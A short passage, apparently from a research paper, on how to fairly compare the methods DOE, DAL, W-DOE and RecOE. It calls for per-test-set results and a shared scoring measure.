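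Wan and colleagues ran DOE and DAL themselves. A similar test of W-DOE and RecOE would need separate results for every test set and the same score for all methods, or at least a measure of how much each method gains from its own score.
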